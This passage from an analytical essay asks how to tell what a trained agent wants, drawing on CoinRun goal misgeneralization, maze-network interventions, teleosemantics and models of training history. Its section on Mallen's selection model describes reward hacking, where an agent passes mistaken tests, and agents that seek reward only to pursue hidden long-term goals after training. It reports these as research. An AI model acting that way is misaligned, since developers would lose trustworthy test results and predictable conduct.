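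Simplicity does not rule out the second description, because turning p and R into their opposites takes only a few extra symbols, which leaves the two descriptions about equally simple. Some odd descriptions may be simpler than either. For example, the agent could have no preferences and a planner that always outputs this policy, or it could be rewarded for exactly the actions it takes and have a planner that always chooses the immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such descriptions are among the simplest that fit a policy, in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue less formally that the description a reasonable person would give of a human being is more complex.

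More experiments would not help, because all these descriptions fit the same policy in every situation. The problem is therefore worse than the uncertainty that Amin and Singh removed by changing the environment, since they could assume that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about how the agent plans. For instance, one of the formulas that Langosco and colleagues suggest for testing whether a path looks like the work of an agent makes a path more probable the more reward it earns, which excludes the perversely incompetent agent by assumption.

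The argument counts against the idea that a bias towards simplicity makes it a fact that the network wants the right-hand end, since the rewards and the bias together only explain why the network has its policy. It leaves open whether biases can predict behaviour, because it concerns human preferences and assumes that the observer already knows the full policy.

An etiological theory could supply one of the missing assumptions. Training strengthened the CoinRun agent's movements because they led to the place where the reward was, which is a reason to say that the agent seeks that place rather than tries and fails to avoid it. This rules out the opposite goal but does not settle whether the agent seeks the coin or the end of the level. Armstrong and Mindermann also treat a policy as only a mapping from situations to actions. Two networks with the same policy can compute it differently, and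 one might contain a state that tracks the coin while the other does not.

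## The network's own representations as what decides

An engineer can record and change every number inside a network, which suggests a more direct way to find out what it desires. We look for the internal feature that its choices depend on, and take whatever that feature represents to be what the network desires. Suppose the CoinRun agent has one feature for the coin and another for the right-hand end of the level, and only the coin feature affects where it goes. Then it wants the coin, even though its rewards were consistent with wanting either.

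Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives an example of why behaviour alone can't tell us what a system represents. Maha has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map. But she may also have tried every road in turn, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Only the map represents where the school is. Likewise, an agent that runs to the end of a video game level may contain a state that represents the end, or it may just press right and jump at pits. In the second case, it has no state we could call a desire for the end.

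### Probes and interventions

A network's *activations* are the numbers its units produce for an input. A *probe* is a small, separate model that learns to predict some property of the input from these activations. To probe for the coin, we could record the CoinRun agent's activations on thousands of screens, label each screen with the coin's position, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe can then locate the coin on the remaining screens, the activations carry information about its position.

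The probe has to be simple, usually linear. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that this restriction avoids trivial results, and Yetman adds that a powerful probe might extract information that the network's own later layers can't use. A probe can also detect the wrong feature. In an experiment Yetman discusses, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. On negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so the probes had probably found a feature that merely correlated with truth. The same thing would happen in CoinRun if we trained a coin probe only on the original levels, where it could succeed by reading a feature for the right-hand end, so we would have to train it on levels with displaced coins.

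Even a perfect probe shows only that the network contains the information. A person can know where the nearest church is without wanting to go. In the toy model, V = aC + bE, a probe can show that the network computes C, the coin term, but it would work equally well whether the coin's weight a was 0.9 or 0.1.

An *intervention* changes the network's activations while it is running, and the experimenter observes how its behavior changes. In the toy model, switching C from 0 to 1 while leaving E alone raises V by a, and switching E while leaving C alone raises V by b. The rewards fixed only the sum of a and b, so the intervention measures how that sum is divided between them. This works even if the coin is at the end of every level, provided that the network stores the coin and the end separately enough for us to edit one without the other.

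*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires such an edit to change the intended information without corrupting the rest, and to produce the whole intended course of events, not just a different next output. The edit's effect must also differ from that of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. In CoinRun, we could check that a probe for the end of the level gives the same output before and after we edit the coin feature. An edit that changes nothing doesn't prove the feature is unused, because another part of the network may serve the same function.

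Interventions are therefore necessary for finding desires, but beliefs affect behaviour too. Yetman describes work on a language model trained to continue games of Othello. Researchers found activations that represented which player held each square, and edited them to switch a square from one player to the other. The model then predicted moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board, but it isn't evidence about the model's desires. Yetman limits his account to representations that are supposed to fit the world, so applying it to desires requires a further argument.

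### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agent has two parts that might contain a desire: the critic, which assigned high value to being at the end wall, and the actor, which kept running through it. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin made no significant difference to the critic's value estimates on 950 images. They also calculated which parts of the screen those estimates were most sensitive to. The coin stood out, though no more than the end wall, so the critic may have been slightly sensitive to coins.

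The actor and the critic disagreed even though the critic's estimates guided the actor's training. Reaching the coin ended the level, so in training the actor never had to decide what to do after reaching the wall. At every earlier point, moving right led to places that the critic rated more highly. "Go to the wall and stay there" and "keep moving right" therefore produced the same moves throughout training, so the critic's estimates could not train the actor towards one rather than the other. The problem of co-rewarded features had arisen again inside the agent. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases.

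Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to reward-based learning, seems to place the desire in the critic, so the agent would want to be at the wall. But once training has stopped, the critic's estimates no longer influence the agent's moves. The agent is only weakly comparable to a person who keeps up a habit after ceasing to see any value in it, because people can sometimes use their values to change their habits and the frozen agent cannot.

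If a desire has to guide action, the actor is the better candidate, and it is the part to study if we want to predict where the agent will go. But the experiment doesn't show that the actor represents any goal. It may just have a habit of moving right, like Maha with her right turns. The critic evaluates places but doesn't choose moves, and this experiment couldn't detect any evaluation in the actor, which does choose them. So neither part seems to have been shown to hold a desire. While the agent was still learning, the two parts together did more of what we expect a desire to do.

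### Editing the route through a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese placed somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 area of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

They first tried to predict the network's choice without looking inside it. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances raised this to 82.4%. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when this distance was short, even after they accounted for how far the agent would have to walk. In the toy model's terms,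 a and b were not constants, because the pull of the cheese depended on where it was.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 by 16 numbers. By inspecting them, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations followed the cheese when they moved it. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in a different maze. If the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, this changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it did so in only 11%. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese. (We shouldn't expect 100% in the first test, since cheese in two different places may call for the same move at the fork.)

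The experimenters could redirect the network by setting just one of its 32,768 activations to a high value. The network then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step (a geometric mean) that the network would take the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, that gives about a 1% and a 3% chance of making every move correctly. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the experimenters had not found.

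Editing the channels gives much better evidence than a probe could, but it is less clear what that evidence shows about desire. An edit that sends the network to an empty square may have given it a false belief about where the cheese is. That would still support the claim that the network desires cheese, because it went where the cheese seemed to be, but it would not show that the edited channels *contain* the desire.

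Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports this reading. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector had measured the strength of the network's drive to pursue cheese, we would expect adding it to increase cheese-seeking, unless that drive was already at its maximum. They found that subtracting the vector was often equivalent to stopping the network from detecting the cheese, and a network that can't detect cheese won't head for it, however strong its drive to pursue it.

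By contrast, adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. The experimenters made this vector by comparing the original maze with one where the reachable corner was higher up, so it too may have changed the network's representation of where the corner was.

Mini and colleagues say that the maze network pursues several goals depending on the context, and what they found inside the network fits this. Their evidence doesn't support either "it wants the cheese" or "it wants the corner" as a complete answer, so asking which single goal the network has is the wrong question.

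### Plans and distractions in later agents

Later researchers have controlled agents' behavior more reliably. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. It uses probes to find representations from which the agent forms plans, then edits them to make the agent form and carry out different plans. Edits at the network's third layer succeeded 98.8% of the time when they targeted the agent's own route and 80.6% when they targeted a box's route. Edits built from untrained probes succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively, although the first figure varied widely between repetitions.

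These results are strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans, but an agent that follows an inserted route might be pursuing any of several goals. To identify the goal, we would need to find what makes the agent form one plan rather than another.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model prompted to reach a goal square on a grid. Probes recovered a rough map from its activations, including its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model reliably fetched the key first. The experimenters then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three quarters of its inefficient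 moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

An engineer who had found the goal square in the activations might have concluded that reaching it was the model's only goal. The model was also drawn to the key, but Arghal and colleagues found this only because they thought to test for it. Searching for representations has the same weakness as listing co-rewarded features, since we tend to find the candidates we look for.

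### What makes it a cheese feature

All of this assumes that we know what an internal feature represents. Suppose we find that a single feature in the CoinRun actor determines where the agent goes. On this proposal, the agent desires whatever that feature represents. But in training, the feature would have been active when the coin and the right-hand end were both present. If the feature's content comes from that history, we still have to ask whether it represents the coin or the end, which is the question we hoped to avoid.

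Iwan Williams addresses this kind of problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He considers theories on which internal states represent things because the relations between the states mirror the relations between the things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Such correspondences are easy to find, since patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Williams says a correspondence provides content only if the system *exploits* it, meaning that later processing is sensitive to the internal pattern and the system's success depends on how well that pattern matches the thing represented.

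Interventions can test both conditions only once we know what counts as success, and Williams uses training history to determine that. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A language model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was only to predict what people write. Williams argues that a model trained solely to predict text has the task of prediction, while later training on human ratings can give it the task of answering correctly.

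To decide between two candidate contents, he suggests adjusting the network's internal pattern to fit one better, then the other, and seeing which adjustment makes the network more successful. He notes that this works only if the candidates don't match perfectly. Pairing countries with their capitals differs from pairing them with the cities people most often mention alongside them, since Australia probably appears more often with Sydney than with Canberra. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so any adjustment that fits one better also fits the other better.

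We could run the test on a level with a displaced coin, but the result would depend on our standard of success. Suppose the actor has a feature that marks a place, normally the right-hand end, and the agent always heads for the marked place. We edit the feature to mark the coin, and the agent collects the coin. If success means touching the coin, the edit has helped and the feature was supposed to mark the coin all along, but if success means reaching the end, the edit has done harm and the feature was already correct. The agent does the same thing either way. So the intervention shows how the feature controls the agent, but our judgment of what the feature represents still depends on what we take training to have reinforced.

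Williams, like Shea, ties success to what stabilized a disposition. His theory therefore favours the coin as the goal, and running past it would be an error, as it is on Millikan's theory.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a theory like Millikan's to the internal states of a language system. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and a learning algorithm adjusts these numbers according to how the word occurs in text. Mallory argues that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. This shows that an etiological theory can give internal states specific contents, although they may not be the ones we would expect. The embedding for "coin" would describe the contexts of the word, not a piece of money.

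Mallory also classes embeddings as *pushmi-pullyu* representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe and direct. A hen's food call, for example, indicates where the food is and brings the chicks to it. The cheese channels in the maze network may work the same way. If so, there may be no answer to whether an edit changed the network's belief about the cheese or its desire for it, because one state serves as both. Mallory further distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. By analogy, a channel could represent cheese without the whole state that steers the agent being a desire for cheese.

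### Testing the feature on new cases

One reply to the regress is that we can work out what a feature represents by testing it where the candidate interpretations predict different activations, so we don't have to rely on the situations in which training formed it. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese away from the top right, the channels' activations moved with it, which is strong evidence against reading those channels as corner detectors.

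Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the same method in animals. If frogs hunt cardboard cut-outs just as they hunt worms, then the cut-outs must share whatever features the frogs rely on. Baker and colleagues also caution that unnatural stimuli may engage different internal mechanisms, and the same caution applies to networks. No test rules out every other candidate feature. The agents that learned to find a yellow line often relied on single colour channels, and what we call "cheese" could be a similar pattern of brightness. This is tolerable for prediction, because we only need to separate the candidates that would lead to different behaviour in the situations we care about.

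If a feature represents whatever it responds to in our tests, then its present dispositions fix its content and its history is irrelevant, contrary to the etiological theory. It is also hard to see how the feature could misrepresent anything. If a feature that we took to represent cheese also responded to a lemon, we would have to say that it represented cheese or lemons. Baker and colleagues make this point about any view that treats representation as merely carrying information.

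An etiological theorist can partly defend the theory by testing the network *during* training. On Neander's theory, the content depends on what the mechanism responded to while selection was preserving it. Biologists can't test the frog's ancestors, but engineers can save copies of a network as it learns and show each one a displaced coin. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that the agent's plan representations emerged at the same time as its planning-like behaviour, so researchers can follow a representation through training. If the feature responded only to the end of the level in the copies saved while reward was strengthening its connection to the agent's moves, the theorist has a historical reason to say that it represents the end. But the theorist learns this from experiments on past versions of the network, and could not have learned it from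 a record of levels and rewards.

### A longer history

The other reply is that a feature may be older than the desire it now serves, and that earlier training may have included cases where the candidates differed. Suppose a network first learned to sort pictures of coins from pictures of walls, and then trained on CoinRun with the coin always at the end. The earlier training would have given its coin feature a definite content. The later training would only have connected that feature to the agent's moves, and we could measure how strongly by intervening on the feature. Language models are the obvious place to look for this, because they learn many concepts before anyone rewards them for anything.

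The maze network is a modest example within a single course of training. Its cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, so in most training mazes the cheese was not in the exact corner. An etiological theorist can therefore say that the training history itself separated cheese from corner, and that the cheese channels got their content from that history. The CoinRun agents trained only on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end, so any coin feature they had must have formed without such variation.

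But a representation doesn't always keep its earlier content when it is put to a new use. Baker and colleagues mention the part of the brain that responds to written words, which may have evolved to represent faces and objects before it was used for reading. They allow that a state can acquire a new representational role in this way without any error. Similarly, a network that already had a feature representing coins before it was trained in CoinRun might come to use that feature as a sign that the level was about to end. To decide whether the feature still represented coins, the theorist would have to say which part of its history counts. The most recent part would be the training in CoinRun, where coins and the end of the level went together.

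## Whether knowing the history improves prediction

Suppose two CoinRun agents have identical weights. One was trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The other was never trained, and an engineer copied the first agent's weights into it. Given the same screen, both agents assign the same probability to each action as the other does, because each network computes its output only from the screen and the weights. Someone who already knows the weights would therefore not change their predictions after learning which agent is the copy.

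One fact *screens off* another when, once we know the first, the second adds nothing to a prediction. Here the weights and the input screen off the history:

P(action | weights, input, history) = P(action | weights, input)

This holds however unfamiliar the input is. If the agent carries a memory from one step to the next, we also need to know that memory. If it is still learning, we also need to know the learning algorithm, its stored state, and the future rewards. Once we know these, the training history again adds nothing to the prediction.

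The equation applies to someone who can work out what the weights imply, and engineers usually can't. Instead, they usually run the network in the new situation and watch what it does. Where that is possible, it is a better guide than any theory of what the network will pursue. But some situations are too expensive or dangerous to stage, and there are others that nobody has thought of. An engineer choosing between two ways of training a network also has no trained network to run. In all these cases, the history might be worth knowing.

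### Swampman and structuring causes

Swampman raises the same issue about people. In Davidson's story, chance produces a physical replica of Davidson that moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. In the passage that opens *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014), Davidson concludes that the replica can't recognize his friends, because it never knew them. He doesn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

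*What really lives in the swamp* sets out many people's objection that such a creature would of course see, plan and wonder. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* reports Papineau's reply, which compares an etiological theory to the claim that water is H₂O. We can imagine another chemical that behaves exactly like water without refuting that claim. Likewise, the theory only has to fit the minds that exist. This may save the theory of content, but it doesn't help the theory predict behaviour. Davidson's friends predict Swampman's behaviour very well by supposing that he remembers them, although on an etiological theory he doesn't.

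Swampman's friends would probably predict his behavior worse if they knew only how he formed, since things that form by chance in a swamp can almost never hold a conversation. A history helps us predict because it is evidence about the present state. A past like Davidson's normally produces a brain like Davidson's, so the friends infer the brain from the past. They are wrong about Swampman's past but still infer the right brain.

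*Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if some past process shaped it for a purpose. It is structurally optimized if the hypothesis that it serves a purpose predicts its features well, whatever its past. Swampman is optimized only in the structural sense, which is all his friends need to predict his behavior. If meaning is based on structure, however, "1+1=2" would mean something even if drifting gas particles happened to spell it. An engineer can accept this drawback, but an etiological theorist who adopts the structural sense has abandoned the claim that meaning depends on history.

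Dretske's work suggests a different reply, that history explains something the present state leaves unexplained. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* comes just before its effect and is regularly followed by it. A *structuring cause* is whatever made the triggering cause produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. In CoinRun, a pit on the screen triggers a jump, and training is the structuring cause because it connected pits to jumps. We can learn from the weights that pits lead to jumps in this network, but we need its history to explain why it has those weights and not others.

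*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common criticism of Dretske's account, which is that it explains why a type of state causes a type of movement but not how the content of a state makes a difference on each occasion. The criticism matters less for prediction, because an engineer mostly wants to know what a type of state will do. If we know that someone has installed software that reverses a mouse, we can predict that the cursor will go left when the mouse goes right, without reading any code. Once we know the code on the machine, knowing about the installation adds nothing to the prediction, but the installation is much easier to find out about.

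We can make that prediction only because we know what the software does to a computer. Similarly, knowing that the coin was at the end for 200 million steps helps us predict what a network will do only if we know what such training does to such a network. *Teleological Functionalism*, a dissertation on the philosophy of mind, objects more generally that knowing what served one's ancestors isn't enough to know what one is doing now. An engineer needs a rule for working out the present state from the history, and Brown and Young tried to find one.

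### The choices of 298 agents

Brown and Young trained their agents in 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze contained a goal object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one goal each for 3 million steps. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps, each on a second goal, which produced 96 more agents. A further 190 agents had a *distractor*, a second object that brought no reward, in the maze at some point in training. Without a distractor, the colour and the shape of the goal always occurred together, as the coin and the right-hand end did in CoinRun.

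To test the agents, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze. They used 24 objects, some in a colour or shape that had never been a goal, and ran every agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs. In each episode, they recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

They first checked whether an agent's choices formed any pattern. They gave each object a score, s, and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

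1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would prefer in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The training had not required the agents to choose consistently between objects they had never seen together.

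The scores behind this figure came from watching the same agent, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of training history. The experimenters found a link to history when they compared agents with different training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the agents trained in two stages, a feature that belonged only to the first goal kept much of its value.

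Early training could also stop later values from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than one trained only on the red cross. Because it already valued red, the second stage mostly strengthened that value. Reversing the order of two goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they shared none.

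### How much the earlier stages added

Their model predicts an agent's choices from a description of its training. It represents each agent, in reality a network with 4.8 million parameters, by ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. For each training stage, it simulates 100 small steps that make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. The second stage starts with the numbers from the end of the first. Of the model's 57 fitted parameters, 55 determine how fast training raises the value of each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. The other two set the starting value and the strength of the bonus for randomness.

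The model needs these fitted parameters to predict how an agent will value features that always occurred together in training. The description "trained on a black cross" identifies the two features but not how much the agent values each. In the fitted model, the learning rate is 8.9 for crosses and 1.6 for black, which is also the colour of the maze walls. If we ignore the starting value, shape accounts for about 87% of the value the agent learns to place on a black cross.

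To find out which parts of the history mattered, Brown and Young compared the full model with one version that ignored the order of the stages and another that ignored every stage but the last. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones exactly.

| Version of the model | Error on agents left out of the fitting | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting only to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
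|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Ignores all stages but the last | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | No preference predicted |

The percentages in the last column come from models fitted to all the agents. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the figures fell to 79.0%, 78.6% and 71.7%. The 79.0% should probably be compared with the 89.73% from watching the agents themselves.

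On the agents left out of the fitting, knowing only the last stage gives about three quarters of the full model's improvement over guessing. Knowing which goals came earlier gives nearly all of the rest. Knowing their order adds almost nothing, and the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the standard error of either figure. That difference is somewhat misleading, though, because order can't matter for agents with only one stage. In the harder test, where the model was fitted without any two-stage agents, ignoring the order raised the error from 0.185 to 0.202. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for little of the variation in preferences. They add that their model may not fully capture the effect.

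They also fitted a value for each feature directly to each agent's choices, without using its history. This gave an error of 0.125, compared with 0.151 for the full model fitted to the same data. Observing an agent's choices was therefore more useful than knowing its history, as we would expect if the history adds no information once the present state is known. Some of the advantage must also come from fitting 2,980 numbers instead of 57. Still, the full model, which used the history, achieved almost nine tenths of the direct fit's improvement over guessing.

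These numbers may not carry over to other networks, or to training with more than two stages. Brown and Young think the many similar training sequences partly make up for having only one random seed per agent. The model also depends on a list of features that people drew up in advance. If an agent had learned to look for something other than a colour or a shape, the model would have had no number for it.

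### The same rewards in a different order

The coin example shows why order can matter. Earlier, with scales of 1 for the coin and 3 for the right-hand end, training on levels with the coin at the end left the coin worth 0.1 and the end worth 0.9. Training can also include a second kind of level, in which the coin lies halfway along a corridor and the run stops when the agent touches it. The agent can't avoid the coin, and it gets its reward without reaching the end.

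Suppose the agent trains on the corridor levels first. Only the coin feature is active when the reward comes, so training raises the coin's value to 1 and leaves the value of the right-hand end at 0. When the coin then moves to the right-hand end, the agent already predicts a reward of 1 and receives 1, so there is no error. The weights don't change, and the value of the end stays at 0.

In the reverse order, the first stage leaves the coin worth 0.1 and the end worth 0.9. In the corridor, the predicted reward at the coin is 0.1 and the actual reward is 1. Again only the coin feature is active, so the whole correction goes to the coin's value, which rises to 1, while the end's value stays at 0.9.

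The rewarded episodes are the same in both cases, and both agents will collect the coin in either kind of level, so an engineer who watched them there could not tell them apart. But in a level without a coin, the first agent has no reason to go anywhere, while the second heads for the end. If a level has a coin and an end in opposite directions, the first agent never prefers the end, but the second does when the end is more than about 105 steps nearer than the coin, since 0.999¹⁰⁵ is about 0.9.

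Psychologists call the first of these results *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light means food will learn little about a tone later played with the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking in animals.

The example depends on the agent never reaching an empty end. If it did, it would receive nothing after predicting 0.9, and its value for the end would start to fall. The two kinds of level must also come in separate stages. If training mixed them, only values of 1 for the coin and 0 for the end would fit both, and training would approach these values whichever kind came first. Order therefore matters most when a later stage doesn't test what the agent learned earlier.

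On Millikan's theory, both agents want the coin, because the coin explains every reward in both histories. Since the two agents have the same etiological content but behave differently, that content can't predict the difference. We can predict it from the order of the stages if we also know the scales. With equal scales, the second agent would value the end at 0.5 instead of 0.9, and if its network couldn't detect the end, the agent would value it at 0.

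An etiological theorist could instead determine the content from what each update strengthened. The first agent then wants only the coin, and the second wants both the coin and the end, which fits how they behave. But the theorist must trace the updates to reach this verdict, and anyone who has traced them can already predict what the agents will do. Saying what the agents "want" may be a useful summary of that prediction, but it adds no information.

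### Reasoning from what training selects

An engineer who has trained one large system doesn't have hundreds of similar ones to fit a predictive model to. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay by Mallen, describes a way to reason from the training process alone. It treats an AI system as a set of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what the system does. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others according to the behaviour they cause. We judge a pattern by asking what actions it would lead to and how far those actions would cause the pattern to have influence after training. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about a certain outcome. Mallen uses the term only to model what a system does and doesn't claim that anything inside it is structured like a desire.

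This reasoning can rank motivations that earn different rewards. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes, and 5 of 100 tests contain mistakes. An agent that wants to write correct code scores 95, while one that wants to pass every test, including the mistaken ones, scores 100. Training therefore tends to favour the second agent, even if the developers wanted the first. This prediction relies on the record of rewards and the assumption that training finds the motivation that earns the most reward.

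That assumption often fails. Mallen thinks that many current models finish training without learning tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. A low score can also change an agent in more than one way. If an agent wants to do what its developers want, training might add a desire to pass faulty tests, or it might leave the original desire alone and create a false belief that the developers want the agent to pass them. The two agents would behave alike until the developers convinced them that this wasn't what they wanted, and then only the agent with the false belief would stop.

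The reasoning also gives no way to rank motivations that earn the same reward, and Mallen describes three kinds that could all earn the most. One agent might want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. Another might have a long-term goal and seek reward only so that it can pursue that goal later. A third might have a collection of narrow motivations that together happen to produce the best-rewarded behaviour. All three would act alike in training but could act very differently afterwards.

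To choose between them, Mallen appeals to what he calls *implicit priors*, which include the effects of earlier training and any tendency of the learning process to favour simple or fast computations. He compares the method to Bayesian inference, in which we adjust our initial probabilities in light of the evidence. The coin and the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the evidence doesn't favour either, and the prediction depends entirely on the priors. Brown and Young estimated the corresponding biases from their agents' choices, whereas Mallen argues for his priors informally, and some of his arguments support opposite conclusions. For example, the number of possible long-term goals counts in favour of the second agent, but the extra reasoning it has to do counts against it.

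Mallen grants that the model would be of little help if training were strongly path-dependent, meaning that each change depended heavily on the patterns already present. An agent penalized early in training for an exploit might never try it again, even though a subtler version would earn more. The model also cannot distinguish the two coin agents, because its predictions depend on which motivations earn reward, and those are the same for both. Order had only a small average effect in Brown and Young's mazes, which is mildly encouraging, but their agents had at most two stages of training and no opportunity to avoid a strategy because of an early penalty.

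### Limits on predicting from behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer with no estimate of the biases can infer about what a system will do in a new situation from what it has done so far. They consider a system that chooses whatever action it believes will give the best result, and they assume that it is right about the effects of its actions in the training environment. The observer doesn't know the rest of the system's *world model*, its picture of what causes what.

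In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease. Treatment 1 makes 60% of patients well and treatment 0 makes 40% well, so the system chooses treatment 1. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the training data exactly. In one, the second drug makes treatment 1 better, by 80% to 20%. In the other, it makes treatment 0 better, by 80% to 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system has, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

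We can work out how much the data leave open. In training, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. For them the drug changes nothing, so what the observer saw still holds. Half of them got well under treatment 0 and all of them under treatment 1, which is 20% and 40% of all patients. About the other 60% we know nothing. In the worst case for treatment 1, it helps none of them and treatment 0 helps them all. The advantage of treatment 1 in the system's world model is therefore at least

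0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

A similar calculation for treatment 0 gives −0.8. Neither number is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The result would be different if the new condition had been common in training. Suppose 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, and the share of all patients who had it and got well was 70% under treatment 1 and 30% under treatment 0. Then treatment 1 is better by at least 0.7 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3, and the observer can be sure that the system won't choose treatment 0. Observing the system in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no past behaviour rules out any decision if the system learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how.

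All of this assumes the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned to pursue a proxy, such as its own idea of health instead of measured health. If the observer can assume that the proxy indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement does, the −0.4 falls to −0.64. Without any assumption about how the two are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can infer nothing about new situations.

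Even with a known goal, these bounds are very wide for CoinRun. Suppose reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the new condition is a coin placed away from the end. If training never included that condition, the guaranteed advantage of going for the coin is −1. If 2% of the training levels included it, and on those levels going for the coin always earned a reward of 1 while going to the end always earned 0, the guarantee improves only to 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Yet in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, 2% was enough to make agents run past the coin much less often. Both results can hold because the bound covers every world model that fits the data, including very strange ones, while the networks that training produced were a much narrower group. To predict that group, an engineer needs evidence about how similar networks have responded to similar training.

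## Evidence from language models trained in stages

The maze agents started from random weights, so they learned to tell features apart in the same levels where they earned rewards. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, in a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then *fine-tune* it on a smaller collection, by having it imitate example answers or by rewarding it for completing tasks. Features that always occur together in fine-tuning have often occurred separately in pretraining. For example, a fine-tuning set might contain only Spanish answers in capital letters, but the pretraining text also includes Spanish in lower case and English in capitals.

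Knowing that a model has separate concepts of Spanish and capitals doesn't tell us which one fine-tuning will strengthen. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and all in capitals. The model learned both habits and kept them when answering other questions. Training doesn't have to favour one habit over the other, because a model can write in Spanish and in capitals at once, whereas a CoinRun agent can't go to both the coin and the right-hand end when they are in different places.

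### Narrow training and broad misconduct

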